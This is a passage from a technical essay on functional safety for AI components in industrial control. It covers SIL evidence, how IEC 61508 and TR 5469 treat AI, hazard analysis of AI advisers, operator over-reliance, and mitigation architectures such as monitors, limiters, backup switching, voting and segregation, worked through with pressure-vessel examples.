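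For these systems, the argument depends on whether the tests represent real demands. The tests must be a random sample of the conditions the function will face, in realistic proportions, and someone must be able to judge correctly whether each response was right. Suppose the simulator leaves out pressure rises caused by contaminated feedstock, which make up 2 per cent of real ones, and the model misses them all. The model could pass a million simulated demands and still have a PFD of at least 0.02, which is no better than SIL 1. The vessel's allowance is smaller, at 0.002, and the model would exceed it by missing just one omitted kind of rise that accounts for more than one demand in 500.

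Counting the tests correctly is also difficult. If an engineer cuts one recorded pressure rise into 100 overlapping pieces, the test contains 100 inputs but only about one independent demand. The record must normally be free of failures too. If the testers decide in advance to allow one failure, the requirement rises from about 3/p to 4.7/p, or from 300 demands to about 475 for SIL 2, so Bloomfield and Rushby's claim that a failure makes the necessary number of tests astronomical is too strong here. Retraining the model in response to the failure is a larger setback, because the new model has no test record.

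The same thing happens after installation if the model changes. A frozen model's test record stays valid only while the plant continues to resemble the tests, and an updated model needs a new record. Rerunning the old simulated demands takes little effort, but they lose their value as evidence once developers have used them to tune the model. Lohn is less pessimistic about changed conditions than many critics. In his experiments, the performance of image classifiers declined gradually as inputs moved away from the training data, sometimes at a rate comparable to that of people. A gradual decline may leave time to notice a problem, but a function allowed one miss in 500 can exceed that limit long before anyone sees a difference in daily operation.

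### What IEC 61508 says about AI

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard, has tables grading techniques for each SIL. Braband and Schäbe quote the entry "Artificial intelligence / fault correction", graded "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. Many readers take it as a verdict on AI in general. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, conclude that the standard "practically" forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. The chipmaker Analog Devices, in the blog post *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, interprets the entry as advice against AI above SIL 1, with no recommendation either way at SIL 1.

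Braband and Schäbe read the entry more narrowly. It lists AI together with fault correction, and the next row of the table concerns dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault. They take both rows as warnings against control systems that react unpredictably to their own faults. On this reading, the entry does not apply to AI that performs the control function itself, because that use of AI is not a reaction to a fault.

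An explanatory clause in Part 7 of the standard, C.3.9, supports this argument. It says AI can help with fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervision in "diverse" channels, which engineers build in different ways so that they are less likely to fail together. Analog Devices quotes part of the clause as a hopeful sign but omits the reason that follows. The clause says AI can do this efficiently because its rules might come directly from the specifications, and engineers can check the rules against them. That reason applies to rule-based programs, such as the expert systems of the 1980s, but not to neural networks, which have no such rules to check. The clause is therefore not permission for opaque AI to run a safety function.

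The narrow reading fits the text better, and "not recommended" is weaker than a prohibition. But the narrow reading makes less practical difference than it may seem. Sovrano and Masetti list the properties that, according to the standard, AI may compromise: correctness against the specification, freedom from design faults, understandability, predictable behaviour and a design that engineers can verify and test. A learned model that decides when to close a valve puts these at risk just as much as one that corrects faults. The real obstacle in IEC 61508 is its general requirement for evidence about software, which would apply even if the standard had never mentioned AI.

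The upcoming third edition replaces this ambiguity with the technology classes of TR 5469. According to the draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, the standard applies to class I software directly and to class II software in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440. The scope does not list class III software, and a note says only that SILs can apply to the hardware that runs it. The draft scope of the software part, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 3*, is harder to interpret. It mentions class III alongside class II in a sentence with words missing, and it does not make either class conditional on TS 22440.

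If the wording of Part 1 does not change, engineers will have a recognised route for using a learned model inside a safety function, provided they can find methods to assure the properties it needs. Opaque AI for which no such methods exist will still have no route. The route also depends on TS 22440, and neither that nor the new edition is finished. The project entry for IEC (2026) lists voting on Part 1 as closing on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the edition.

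### Verified networks, missed hazards and human operators

Some neural networks are small enough for engineers to prove how they will behave. A proof covers every input in a stated range, while a test covers only one, so a proof can replace a great deal of testing. For the vessel's model, engineers might prove that the valve always closes above 3.75 bar, whatever the temperature and inflow. Such networks are an exception to premise 3, so the conclusion applies only to AI that engineers cannot check in this way.

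But a proof needs an exact statement to prove. A fixed rule already closes the valve at 3.75 bar. The reason for using a model is to recognise a dangerous trend earlier, and nobody has defined exactly what counts as one. Bloomfield and Rushby see the same gap in perception systems. Researchers can prove that small changes to the input of a relatively simple system will not change its output. Such proofs are useful because changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a completely different answer. But the proofs have not scaled to systems such as a self-driving car's object detector. Even a network that is stable under small changes can be wrong, for example by consistently failing to recognise a person in a reflective suit.

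A second counter-argument is that refusing to use AI leaves some hazards unaddressed. Simple sensors can be very dependable and still fail to detect some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. Adler and Klaes warn that the present rules may keep autonomous machines off the European market even where the machines would make work safer.

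Suppose that one in 50 dangerous pressure rises in the vessel is so fast that closing the valve at 3.75 bar comes too late. Even perfect hardware would leave the vessel exposed on 2 per cent of demands. A model that recognised half of these fast rises in advance would halve that exposure, even though a 50 per cent miss rate is far too high for any SIL.

This objection seems to me the most serious of the three because it compares whole systems rather than components, but it does not refute the four premises. It supports adding the model at usage level C, with no credit for risk reduction and with the fixed limit still able to close the valve whatever the model does.

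The objection is harder to answer when no conventional sensor can do the job, as when a vehicle must recognise pedestrians on an open road. Designers can sometimes change the job. Bloomfield and Rushby, for example, suggest running an autonomous shuttle on its own isolated track, where it no longer needs sophisticated perception. If that is impossible or too costly, designers have to weigh the weaker evidence for an AI function against the harm of not having one, and the four premises do not settle that choice.

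Finally, people already perform safety functions, and nobody can inspect their design. The draft of IEC 61508-1 acknowledges that a person can form part of a safety-related system. People also fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the 1989 crash of a British Midland Boeing 737 near Kegworth. A fan blade broke in the left engine, and smoke filled the cabin. The pilots knew earlier models, in which the cabin air came from the right engine, so they attributed the smoke to that engine and shut it down, although several instruments correctly indicated a fault in the left one. The left engine then failed, and 47 people died.

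Opacity alone doesn't disqualify a component, since industries accept human operators, who are also opaque, on other evidence. According to Lohn, operators pass tests, accumulate supervised hours and remain subject to checks on their fitness for duty, and critical systems have developed over a century to tolerate their mistakes. Some of this evidence transfers poorly to AI. Operators differ, so they are unlikely to all make the same mistake at once, whereas 1,000 copies of a model share every flaw. A driving examiner can also assume that a person who stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will stop for one in a red coat, but that assumption has to be tested for a learned model.

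Because copies of a model are identical, testers can examine one more thoroughly than they could examine every member of a workforce. This advantage and the risk of failure across a whole fleet are among Lohn's main reasons for applying software standards to AI for now. In 2020, he considered licensing AI more like an operator a promising direction, but not a near-term solution.

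## Hazard analysis of an indirect role

An AI component outside the safety function needs no SIL of its own, but engineers still have to show that the plant is safe enough when the component is wrong. IET would excuse them from analysing the AI's failures only if they can show that under no conditions can it affect human safety, which roughly corresponds to level D. At level C, the analysis has four steps:

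1. List everything the AI can change and everyone it can influence.
2. Suppose that each output is wrong, late, missing, or plausible but false.
3. Trace what happens next, as far as the accident.
4. Check which protection layers would still work regardless of what the AI did.

### From an output to an accident

The first step covers people as well as equipment. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work to AI and argues that analysts should look for hazards in the whole system rather than in the model alone. For the pressure vessel, the hazard is a pressure above 3.75 bar with the shutdown valve open. A wrong recommendation from an AI adviser is only one possible cause. Leveson observes that accidents often occur when a controller's picture of the process no longer matches its actual state. Operators have such a picture too,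 so an adviser with no connection to the valves can contribute to an accident by misleading them about the process.

For the second step, engineers can borrow from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team uses guide words to imagine deviations in each part of a process. IET's guide words include "none", "too much", "too late" and "opposite". They work well for missing or mistimed outputs but are little help with outputs that look right and are false. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, therefore adds words such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". His example is a self-driving factory vehicle that mistakes a reflective floor for open space. Chambers is a scientist at HSE, but his slides do not state HSE policy.

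For an adviser that recommends operating pressures and comments on alarms, the second and third steps might produce this table:

| Adviser's output | What happens next | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong: recommends 3.7 bar instead of 3.1 | Ordinary fluctuations take the pressure past 3.75 bar | More demands on the shutdown function |
| Late: recommends less inflow only after a feedstock change | The pressure rises before operators act | More demands on the shutdown function |
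| Missing: the screen freezes on an old recommendation | Operators take it for current advice | Slower response by operators |
| Plausible but false: blames a high-pressure alarm on a faulty sensor | Operators dismiss the alarm | Loss of the alarm as a protection layer |

IET suggests including a data scientist in the team, because other members may not know how learned models fail. Many companies do much less. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people who worked on or taught about complex systems. They found that the teams using formal hazard analysis were mainly in regulated industries. Interviewees described existing methods as too slow for modern software development, and some teams tracked hazards in spreadsheets. Analysts also had trouble breaking an AI system into parts when they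 did not understand its algorithms.

Eight interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but the last problem applies to any opaque model. It matters less for an indirect role, because an analyst can suppose that a recommendation is wrong without knowing what would make the model produce it.

### The effect on the protection layers

Consider a simpler version of the vessel, with no relief valve. The high-pressure alarm has its own sensor, so engineers can count the operators' response to it as a protection layer. A dangerous pressure rise occurs 0.1 times a year, the alarm layer fails once in 10 demands, and the shutdown function fails once in 100:

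0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year

The plant then installs an AI adviser. Its recommendations double the rate of upsets, and its comments lead operators to dismiss the alarm every time:

0.2 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.002 accidents a year

Accidents are now 20 times as frequent, although the shutdown function is unchanged. The extra upsets double the rate, and the loss of the alarm multiplies it by ten. If operators dismissed only half of the alarms they used to answer, the alarm layer would fail on 55 per cent of demands and there would be 0.0011 accidents a year, still 11 times the original rate.

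Without the alarm, the plant would return to its original risk only if the shutdown function failed on no more than one demand in 2,000. This is a SIL 3 requirement, and meeting it would probably cost more than preventing the adviser from commenting on alarms. Because the designers rely on the alarm here, an adviser that can lead operators to ignore it has a direct role, as does a model that can hide such an alarm.

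This calculation leaves out what happens after a successful shutdown. IET warns that AI might put a safety system into an abnormal recovery state with a higher risk of harm. Twice as many upsets also mean more restarts, which an analyst would have to assess separately.

### Checking that the layers are independent

Multiplying in this way requires independent layers. Chambers checks for independence in a layer of protection analysis, a worksheet that lists each layer with its probability of failure. In one scenario, the factory vehicle makes a navigation error once in ten years because its surroundings have drifted away from its training data. Four layers stand between the error and a collision:

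| Layer | Assumed PFD | Chambers's note on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection inside the vehicle | 0.1 | May fail together with the main AI if both learned from similar data |
| Remote override by an operator | 0.1 | Depends on the operator's fatigue and reaction time |
| Separate AI that avoids collisions using lidar, a laser distance sensor | 0.01 | A different sensor and algorithm make shared failures less likely |
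| Hard-wired emergency stop, which an operator must press | 0.1 | Independent of the AI software |

Multiplying all the figures gives one collision per million years, well within Chambers's target of one per 100,000. But this result doesn't account for the dependencies he notes between the safeguards. If the anomaly detector misses whatever the main AI misses, it should get no credit, and the vehicle only just meets the target. The override and the emergency stop both need an operator to notice the vehicle in time. If only one of them is counted, and the detector still gets no credit, the estimate rises to one collision per 10,000 years, ten times the target rate.

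Chambers concludes that analysts cannot assume independence between layers, because AI failures can spread across software boundaries. In his fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a collision, insufficient or biased training data appears in two places. Two safeguards can therefore share a cause of failure even if they run on different computers.

Shared sensor data can cause even more harm. IET gives the example of a sensor network that uses AI to recognise patterns and feeds a safety component. Suppose the vessel has an AI filter that removes noise from the pressure readings before they reach the control system, the alarm and the logic solver. If the filter also removes one genuine pressure rise in ten, none of the three responds to that rise. Those missed rises alone would cause 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 accidents a year, 100 times the original total, so the filter has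 a direct role.

### Eroded operating margins

Advice can also increase the risk even if no single recommendation is wrong. Suppose an adviser recommends a slightly higher pressure each month, always within the approved range, until the vessel runs at 3.4 bar instead of 3. If a blocked outlet then raises the pressure by 0.05 bar a minute, operators have seven minutes before the shutdown at 3.75 bar, down from 15. If the alarm is still set at 3.5 bar, ordinary fluctuations will also trigger it more often, which gives operators a reason to ignore it.

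The shutdown function can lose its margin too. Engineers chose 3.75 bar by calculating how far the pressure would keep rising while the valve closed. If the adviser also recommends a higher inflow, the pressure may rise faster than they assumed, and the valve could close as specified but too late. The function's PFD would not change, because it measures only the probability that the valve fails to close when required.

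A team that examines one output at a time will miss this kind of harm. It also has to ask what state the plant would be in after a year of following the AI's advice, and whether the assumptions behind the trip setting would still hold.

### Scoring failure modes

Many teams score risks instead of calculating accident rates. In a failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), they list the ways each component can fail and score each failure for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number. Chambers's table for the factory vehicle has four rows:

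| Subsystem | Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision system | Misinterprets its surroundings | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
| Data pipeline | Contaminated training data | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Navigation control | Fails to settle on a path | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| Collision avoidance | Hostile interference with sensor input | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

Unusual lighting or an object in an unusual pose could cause the vision system to fail, and the vehicle might then not detect a person in its path. The existing controls are human monitoring and basic visual alarms. Chambers recommends adding real-time checks for abnormal sensor data and more testing in difficult conditions. The table is useful here because the team has to write down the failure, its causes and the weak controls against it, which gives them a reason to test the vision system first.

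The product cannot show that a risk is acceptable. The scores are ranks, so a severity of 10 does not mean twice as much harm as a severity of 5. Multiplying them gives a number with no unit, which cannot be compared with a target such as one accident per 100,000 years. The product can also put failures in a questionable order. Hostile interference has the highest severity in the table but the lowest product, below a navigation failure whose listed effects are poor routes, erratic movements and longer journeys.

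Learned components make the occurrence score particularly uncertain. Engineers can base a valve's score on maintenance records from similar valves, but a vision system's error rate depends on the lighting, the floor and where people stand. The same frozen model might warrant a 5 in one factory and an 8 in another, which alone would raise the product from 315 to 504. Chambers also warns that data quality and drift keep changing the risk, so even regular reassessments can miss changes. To claim that the vision system is safe enough, the team would need measured error rates from representative tests, or protection layers that work when the system fails.

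### Evidence on over-reliance

The least certain number in the vessel calculation is how often operators would follow the adviser and dismiss the alarm. In a well-documented case of over-reliance from 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the driver died. Dobbe reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's design allowed the driver to disengage for long periods and rely too much on the automation. The system had also not been designed to identify a truck crossing its path. Tesla had stressed that drivers must stay attentive. Leveson holds that operator error is a product of the working environment, and that reducing it means changing that environment. On this view, an instruction to stay attentive is a weak safeguard.

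The experimental evidence comes mostly from office work. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants. On tasks beyond the AI's capability, those with AI assistance performed 19 percentage points worse. This is direct evidence that AI can make skilled people worse at a task, but the consultants were not watching a live process or responding to alarms. Forbes India's *When AI takes over thinking* describes a survey by Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft Research in which 319 knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. The survey measured self-reported effort, and less effort does not always mean worse decisions.

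Most of the evidence from industry so far consists of concerns. Burges Salmon's *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive's regulated sectors* reports that over-reliance, loss of skills and warning fatigue came up in HSE's 2025 survey of AI uses. A trade column, SA Instrumentation & Control's *Engineers, AI and the risk of cognitive surrender* (2026), argues that time pressure makes both engineers and experienced operators likely to hand their judgement to AI tools, at a time when many veteran operators have retired. The column gives an experienced practitioner's opinion but does not measure the effect.

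ThinkSHARP, a British project that HSE lists in its work for 2026/27, could provide more relevant evidence. HSE says the project is about how cognitive offloading, which means leaving mental work to a tool, affects human performance. HSE (2026) invited engineers and safety professionals in critical infrastructure and process industries to complete an anonymous survey by 17 April, with optional follow-up interviews. Emlyn Square is running the survey for HSE, and the UK's AI Security Institute funds the project. No results appear to be public yet. The survey should show how professionals use AI, but it would take an experiment or observation at work to show how often they miss a hazard because of it.

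Analysts also lack an established method for quantifying the problem. CREST's *Behavioural Human-AI Reliability in Industrial Control Systems* describes a project to adapt existing human reliability methods to AI-supported decisions, but the project has no outputs yet. For now, an analyst has little basis for claiming that operators would dismiss only half of the alarms. It is safer to assume that the alarm layer always fails and check whether the plant still meets its target. If it doesn't, the case for the adviser depends on an unmeasured human response.

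### When AI helps to write the analysis

A hazard that the team never identifies does not appear in any calculation, and nobody designs a protection layer for it. IET thinks AI tools could help here by prompting a team to consider more possibilities. The results that Siddique cites from other researchers are mixed:

- Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64 per cent of a language model's hazard analysis responses.
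- Qi and colleagues tested four models on HAZOP and judged only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios valid.
- Charalampidou and colleagues found that about half of the unsafe control actions generated by ChatGPT-4 needed correction by an expert.

Mistakes of this kind may already be reaching workplaces. In a survey covered by EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026), 20 per cent of workers said they had witnessed an adverse outcome associated with an error in an AI-written safety document. The figure is a share of workers, not documents, and several workers could have witnessed the same event.

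As with drafted shutdown logic, missing entries are harder to catch than wrong ones. Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" for the way an AI draft narrows what engineers think to look for. His paper is theoretical. He proposes four mechanisms and gives each an illustrative value for the share of a reviewer's ability that remains:

| Mechanism | Share remaining |
|---|---|
| The draft sets the terms for what counts as a relevant failure | 0.8 |
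| Reviewers spend most of their time checking the draft instead of looking for gaps | 0.3 |
| Reviewers doubt and discard findings that the AI did not make | 0.7 |
| Managers shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes | 0.6 |

Multiplied together, these leave about 10 per cent. Siddique assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85 per cent of the hazards and that the AI finds 65 per cent. When the engineer reviews the AI's draft, the expected total is

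0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

The first term is what the AI finds, and the second is what the reviewer adds from the 35 per cent the AI missed. The team therefore finds 68 per cent of the hazards, fewer than the engineer would have found alone. Siddique compares this with three other ways of working. He gets 84 per cent when the AI only formats documents and checks cross-references, 88 per cent when people and AI work separately and then combine their results, and 90 per cent when an engineer finishes an analysis before asking the AI to look for gaps.

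Siddique calculated these percentages from assumed values. He acknowledges that nobody has measured those values in safety engineering, although he says the qualitative conclusions hold across a wide range of them. The comparison is weaker than that suggests because the 88 per cent assumes three human analysts and the 68 per cent assumes one. With a single analyst, his formula for separate work gives 84 per cent, slightly below the figure for the engineer working alone.

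The 90 per cent also assumes that the engineer has as much time as before. Siddique says that time pressure applies to this way of working too, but he leaves it out of the formula. If pressure from managers cuts the engineer's ability to 0.6 of normal, as in the first case, the result falls to about 67 per cent, no better than reviewing an AI draft. Siddique also appears to have made an arithmetic error. He says that reviewing a draft becomes as good as working alone when the AI's capability reaches 74 per cent, but his formula gives 84 per cent with the stated values.

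The mechanisms are still plausible, and the first three fit older research on automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output over one's own judgement. Checking AI tools only for wrong outputs, which Siddique says is the approach in the draft of TS 22440, could miss these mechanisms, because a hazard list whose entries are all correct can still discourage engineers from looking for hazards it omits.

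A team can reduce this risk by writing its own list before anyone consults the AI, provided managers do not cut the time for doing so. Siddique also recommends that assessors ask how the team produced each part of an analysis. Two failure-mode tables can look identical even if engineers worked out one themselves and accepted the other from a model. If the team keeps a dated copy of its original list, an assessor can see which hazards the engineers found and which the AI added.

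## Mitigations in the surrounding system

Once a hazard analysis has identified which wrong outputs could lead to an accident, engineers can reduce how often the AI is wrong or design the rest of the system so that a wrong output does little harm. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, recommend trying the second approach first, because engineers usually want AI for reasons other than safety. In a car, for example, AI can make adaptive cruise control smoother while a separate collision avoidance function, built from radar or lidar and simple rules, handles safety. If the AI misjudges a gap, the separate function brakes to prevent a collision, though the ride is uncomfortable for the passengers.

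Suppose a neural network adjusts the pressure vessel's ordinary control valve. Engineers have five main ways to keep the vessel safe using something simpler than the network.

### An independent monitor

A monitor receives the AI's output and measurements from the plant. It compares them with a safe range that engineers worked out in advance, and either passes the output on or blocks it. At 3 bar, the vessel's monitor might allow any valve opening up to 60 per cent, and at 3.5 bar only up to 20 per cent. If the network outputs 70 per cent, the monitor blocks the command at either pressure. The check does not depend on how the network works, so engineers can develop the monitor as conventional safety software.

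Winther and Fredriksen point out that a monitor that checks the network's outputs will discard any command its rules do not allow, even one that is better than a conventional controller's. Where possible, they prefer to monitor the state of the plant, so that the network can choose any opening until the pressure itself approaches a limit. This leaves less time to correct a mistake, so it suits processes that change slowly.

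A monitor fails if its safe range is wrong or if it relies on a faulty sensor. For cases where engineers cannot write the range as rules, TR 5469 mentions training a second, simpler network to predict how far to trust each output of the first. This may catch some errors, but the monitor is then also a learned model that engineers have to assure.

Blocking a command also leaves open what the valve should do instead. A limiter and a backup controller are two answers to that.

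### A limiter on a conventional controller

*AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems* (Schöning, Riechmann and Pfisterer, 2022) describes a design in which a conventional controller has primary control and the AI only fine-tunes its output. The controller calculates a valve opening, the AI proposes a correction, and a limiter restricts the correction to fixed bounds before adding it. With bounds of plus or minus 5 percentage points, if the controller calculates an opening of 40 per cent and the AI proposes adding 12 points, the valve opens to 45 per cent.

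Schöning and colleagues say that engineers can test such a design against functional safety requirements because the network's influence has a known maximum. They advise against letting a network change the controller's internal settings while a safety-critical process is running, since there are too many possible behaviours to test.

Even a small correction can cause trouble at the end of the valve's range. If the pressure is high and the controller signals the valve to close completely, a correction of +5 points holds it slightly open. Engineers can prevent this by allowing only downward corrections above a certain pressure. A correction that swings between +5 and −5 may also cause oscillations that a constant correction of either value would not, so tests have to cover corrections that change over time as well as the two extremes.

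Tight bounds also remove the benefit of AI. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it merely imitates the limiter. It also says that limits based only on the current input are usually unsuitable for a plant that responds with a delay. The same valve opening may be safe when pressure is falling and dangerous when it is rising.

### A switch to a conventional backup

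The AI and a conventional controller can each calculate a command, with a switch passing one of the commands to the valve. In Winther and Fredriksen's version, a monitor decides in every control cycle whether the AI or the conventional controller will control the next cycle. A plant that adds AI to an existing system already has a suitable backup in its old controller.

How much depends on the switch is different in different plants. If the vessel keeps its separate safety loop, the switch mainly prevents unnecessary shutdowns, and engineers only have to show that the additions cannot impair the loop. If the old control logic was also what kept the plant safe, the monitor and the backup together now carry out the safety function and need a SIL. Winther and Fredriksen would then require evidence for three claims:

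1. The monitor detects that the system has left its defined bounds and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe.
2. The old controller can avoid an unsafe state from that point.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

The second claim is a mathematical condition on the backup. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, write it for a car's emergency braking function EB as

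EB(S) ⊆ S

where S is the set of known safe states. If the braking starts from any state in S, it must keep the car in S. For control systems, TR 5469 mentions barrier functions, a method of calculating a set of states that the plant will not leave under conventional control. The switch acts before the AI can take the plant out of that set. The calculated set is usually smaller than it needs to be, so the switch sometimes acts when the AI would have done no harm.

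Schöning and colleagues regard choosing when to switch to the backup as the difficult part. Suppose the vessel's backup needs four minutes to halt a rise in pressure. If the pressure can rise by 0.05 bar a minute, the monitor must switch at 3.55 bar at the latest to keep it below 3.75 bar. If the pressure can rise by 0.2 bar a minute, the monitor must switch at 2.95 bar, which is below the vessel's normal operating pressure of 3 bar, so the network could never be in control. Winther and Fredriksen likewise say that whether the design is viable without a separate safety loop depends on the speed of the process.

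They also argue that the AI can keep learning in service, because the monitor treats it as a black box whether it learns or not. TR 5469, however, does not provide for learning in service at usage level C. This is sensible because learning can change how often the AI makes dangerous errors, and therefore how often the plant depends on the monitor and the backup.

### Voting between channels

In a voting design, several channels receive measurements of the same situation and each gives an answer. A voter selects the majority answer or, for a quantity such as a valve opening, the middle value. If three networks output valve openings of 40, 42 and 90 per cent, the valve opens to 42 per cent.

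Suppose three networks vote on whether a pressure rise is dangerous, and each misses 1 in 100 dangerous rises. If their misses are independent, the majority vote misses about 3 in 10,000 (3 × 0.01²). If 5 per cent of each network's misses are common to all three, the vote misses about 8 in 10,000. Three copies of one frozen network with identical inputs make the same mistakes, so their vote still misses 1 in 100. TR 5469 lists repeating a computation and voting on the results, which can catch a temporary hardware fault but not a mistake the network learned in training.

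Engineers can also set the valve to shut when any one of the three networks raises an alarm. If the networks' errors are independent, all three would miss only one rise in a million, but false shutdowns would be about three times as common as with a single network.

TR 5469 suggests reducing shared errors by using different development teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors, hardware and types of AI. Different teams can still omit the same case. For example, if no plant has records of pressure rises caused by contaminated feedstock, three separate training sets will all lack them. TR 5469 proposes using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common failures, but the simulator may also omit these pressure rises.

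### Segregation

Complete segregation means the safety function works the same way whatever the AI does. The AI can receive copies of sensor readings and show its results to people, but it cannot send commands to the safety function or use up the computing time, memory or power the function needs.

Software developers already separate components in this way. LDRA's *How software segregation minimizes the impact of AI/ML on safety-critical software* applies a rule from IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, to AI. The rule lets parts of one system have different safety classes if developers show that the less critical parts cannot harm the others, and the separation need not be physical. LDRA, which sells software testing tools, adds that conventional software should treat any data from an AI component as suspect and check it before use.

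In an example from Flehmig and colleagues, an AI warns operators about leaks while a ship takes on compressed hydrogen. The emergency shutdown system's sensors send copies of their readings to the AI, which estimates the size of the leak and forecasts how the gas will spread. If the forecast approaches the concentration at which hydrogen can ignite, about 4 per cent in air, the AI may recommend more ventilation or slower refuelling, and operators decide whether to act. If the measured concentration reaches the limit, a conventional logic solver shuts the operation down automatically.

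The test results show why that shutdown has to remain independent. Across test readings of up to 28 per cent hydrogen, the complete system's forecasts were wrong by 2.5 percentage points on average. That is large compared with the 4 per cent limit, although the error may be smaller near the limit. The system also severely underestimated the largest leaks, for which it had little training data, and Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that it would underestimate the hazard in such cases.

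Copying the readings keeps the AI from disturbing the shutdown, but a stuck sensor would still mislead both systems.

### The TR 5469 architecture and its extension

TR 5469 also describes a reference architecture that combines several of these measures, which Myklebust and colleagues adapt to a logic solver in a safety loop. In their version, sensor readings go to one or more trained AI functions, whose outputs pass through a voter, then limiting logic, then a switch before reaching the valve. A supervisor compares the outputs with a safe domain. It can make the limiting logic restrict an output or make the switch select a backup that does little more than bring the plant to a safe state.

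If the vessel's networks recommend openings of 65, 70 and 72 per cent, for example, the voter selects 70. The limiting logic reduces this to 60, the maximum safe opening at the current pressure. If the networks' recommendations repeatedly exceed the safe limit, the supervisor switches to the backup, which closes the valve.

The diagram allows the supervisor to be a person, conventional software or another AI. If it is conventional software, engineers can use existing methods to assure the component that makes the final decision, but an AI supervisor raises the same assurance problem as the AI it supervises.

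Flehmig and Lundteigen's extension separates monitoring from supervision. A monitoring component observes the AI's inputs, internal processes and outputs. It checks for unfamiliar inputs and declining performance, and reports to a human supervisor, who decides whether to keep using the AI or return to conventional control. An input guard checks for simpler data faults, such as missing values or a reading that never changes.

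The extension also adds an updating component, which retrains the model offline when the supervisor triggers an update. The new model must pass verification before it replaces the old one. Suppose the vessel's feedstock changes gradually over six months. The monitoring component reports that the network's performance is declining, and the supervisor returns control to the conventional controller. Engineers then retrain the network on recent data, test it again and put it back into service.

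A human supervisor can handle changes that take weeks, but not an error that causes harm in a second. Rueß and Burton make this point about emergency braking, which must act faster than a person can. A plant with fast hazards therefore needs an automatic switch or an independent safety loop as well as the supervisor. The supervisor also depends on the monitoring component's reports and may take the absence of a warning as evidence that the AI is working properly.

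There is little evidence yet on how well the extension works. The hydrogen design includes an input guard, a monitoring component and human supervisors. But Flehmig and colleagues left the updating component out of scope, and they say the guard and the monitoring component still need concrete implementation.

### A safety envelope for Hitachi's robots

Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a case in which engineers built and tested such measures. The German research institute developed the design for Hitachi between August 2024 and March 2025, according to its German-language account of the project, *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026). In a simulation, a robot arm had to move a workpiece to a target without hitting a worker who entered its workspace in various ways. The AI that planned the arm's movements had learned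 by trial and error, which gives no guarantee that a planned movement is safe.

The researchers began with a general list of AI risk factors, analysed how each could affect the robot, and chose measures to reduce the relevant risks during operation. Together these measures form an "AI Safety Envelope" that protects, monitors and checks the planner. Fraunhofer IKS presents the envelope as an implementation of the architectural measures in TR 5469.

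The team ran 10,000 simulated scenarios and measured how many the arm completed safely and how many successfully. Both rates matter because an arm that never moved would be safe but useless. Each safety measure improved the safety rate, and all of them together improved it further. The envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the AI could have completed safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS judged the resulting loss of productivity acceptable, but its account of the project gives no figures for either rate.

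The results are good evidence that several measures can be better than one, but they do not show that the robot is safe enough to work beside people. Even if the arm had completed all 10,000 scenarios safely, the rule of three (three divided by the number of tests) would only put the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000. If a real worker entered the workspace ten times an hour, that would allow up to 0.003 dangerous failures an hour, 300 times the limit for SIL 1. Even this estimate would hold only if the simulated workers behaved like real ones. Hitachi describes the project as a basis for future practical implementation.

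### The arithmetic of independence

The benefit of any monitor depends on how often it fails at the same time as the AI. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous error 0.01 times an hour, or once every 100 hours, and the monitor misses one error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the rate of errors that get through is

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 an hour

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the AI's errors have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as a stuck pressure sensor that both of them use. The monitor misses all of these and one in 1,000 of the rest:

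0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0005 an hour

This is about 50 times worse. The table shows what happens if engineers improve the monitor or reduce the shared failures.

| Errors that also blind the monitor | Other errors the monitor misses | Errors that get through per hour | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 | 11 years |
| 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00051 | 82 days |
| 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00050 | 83 days |
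| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00002 | 6 years |

Nearly all the errors that get past the monitor have a shared cause, so making it ten times better at catching other errors would make almost no difference. Giving the monitor its own pressure sensor would be more useful.

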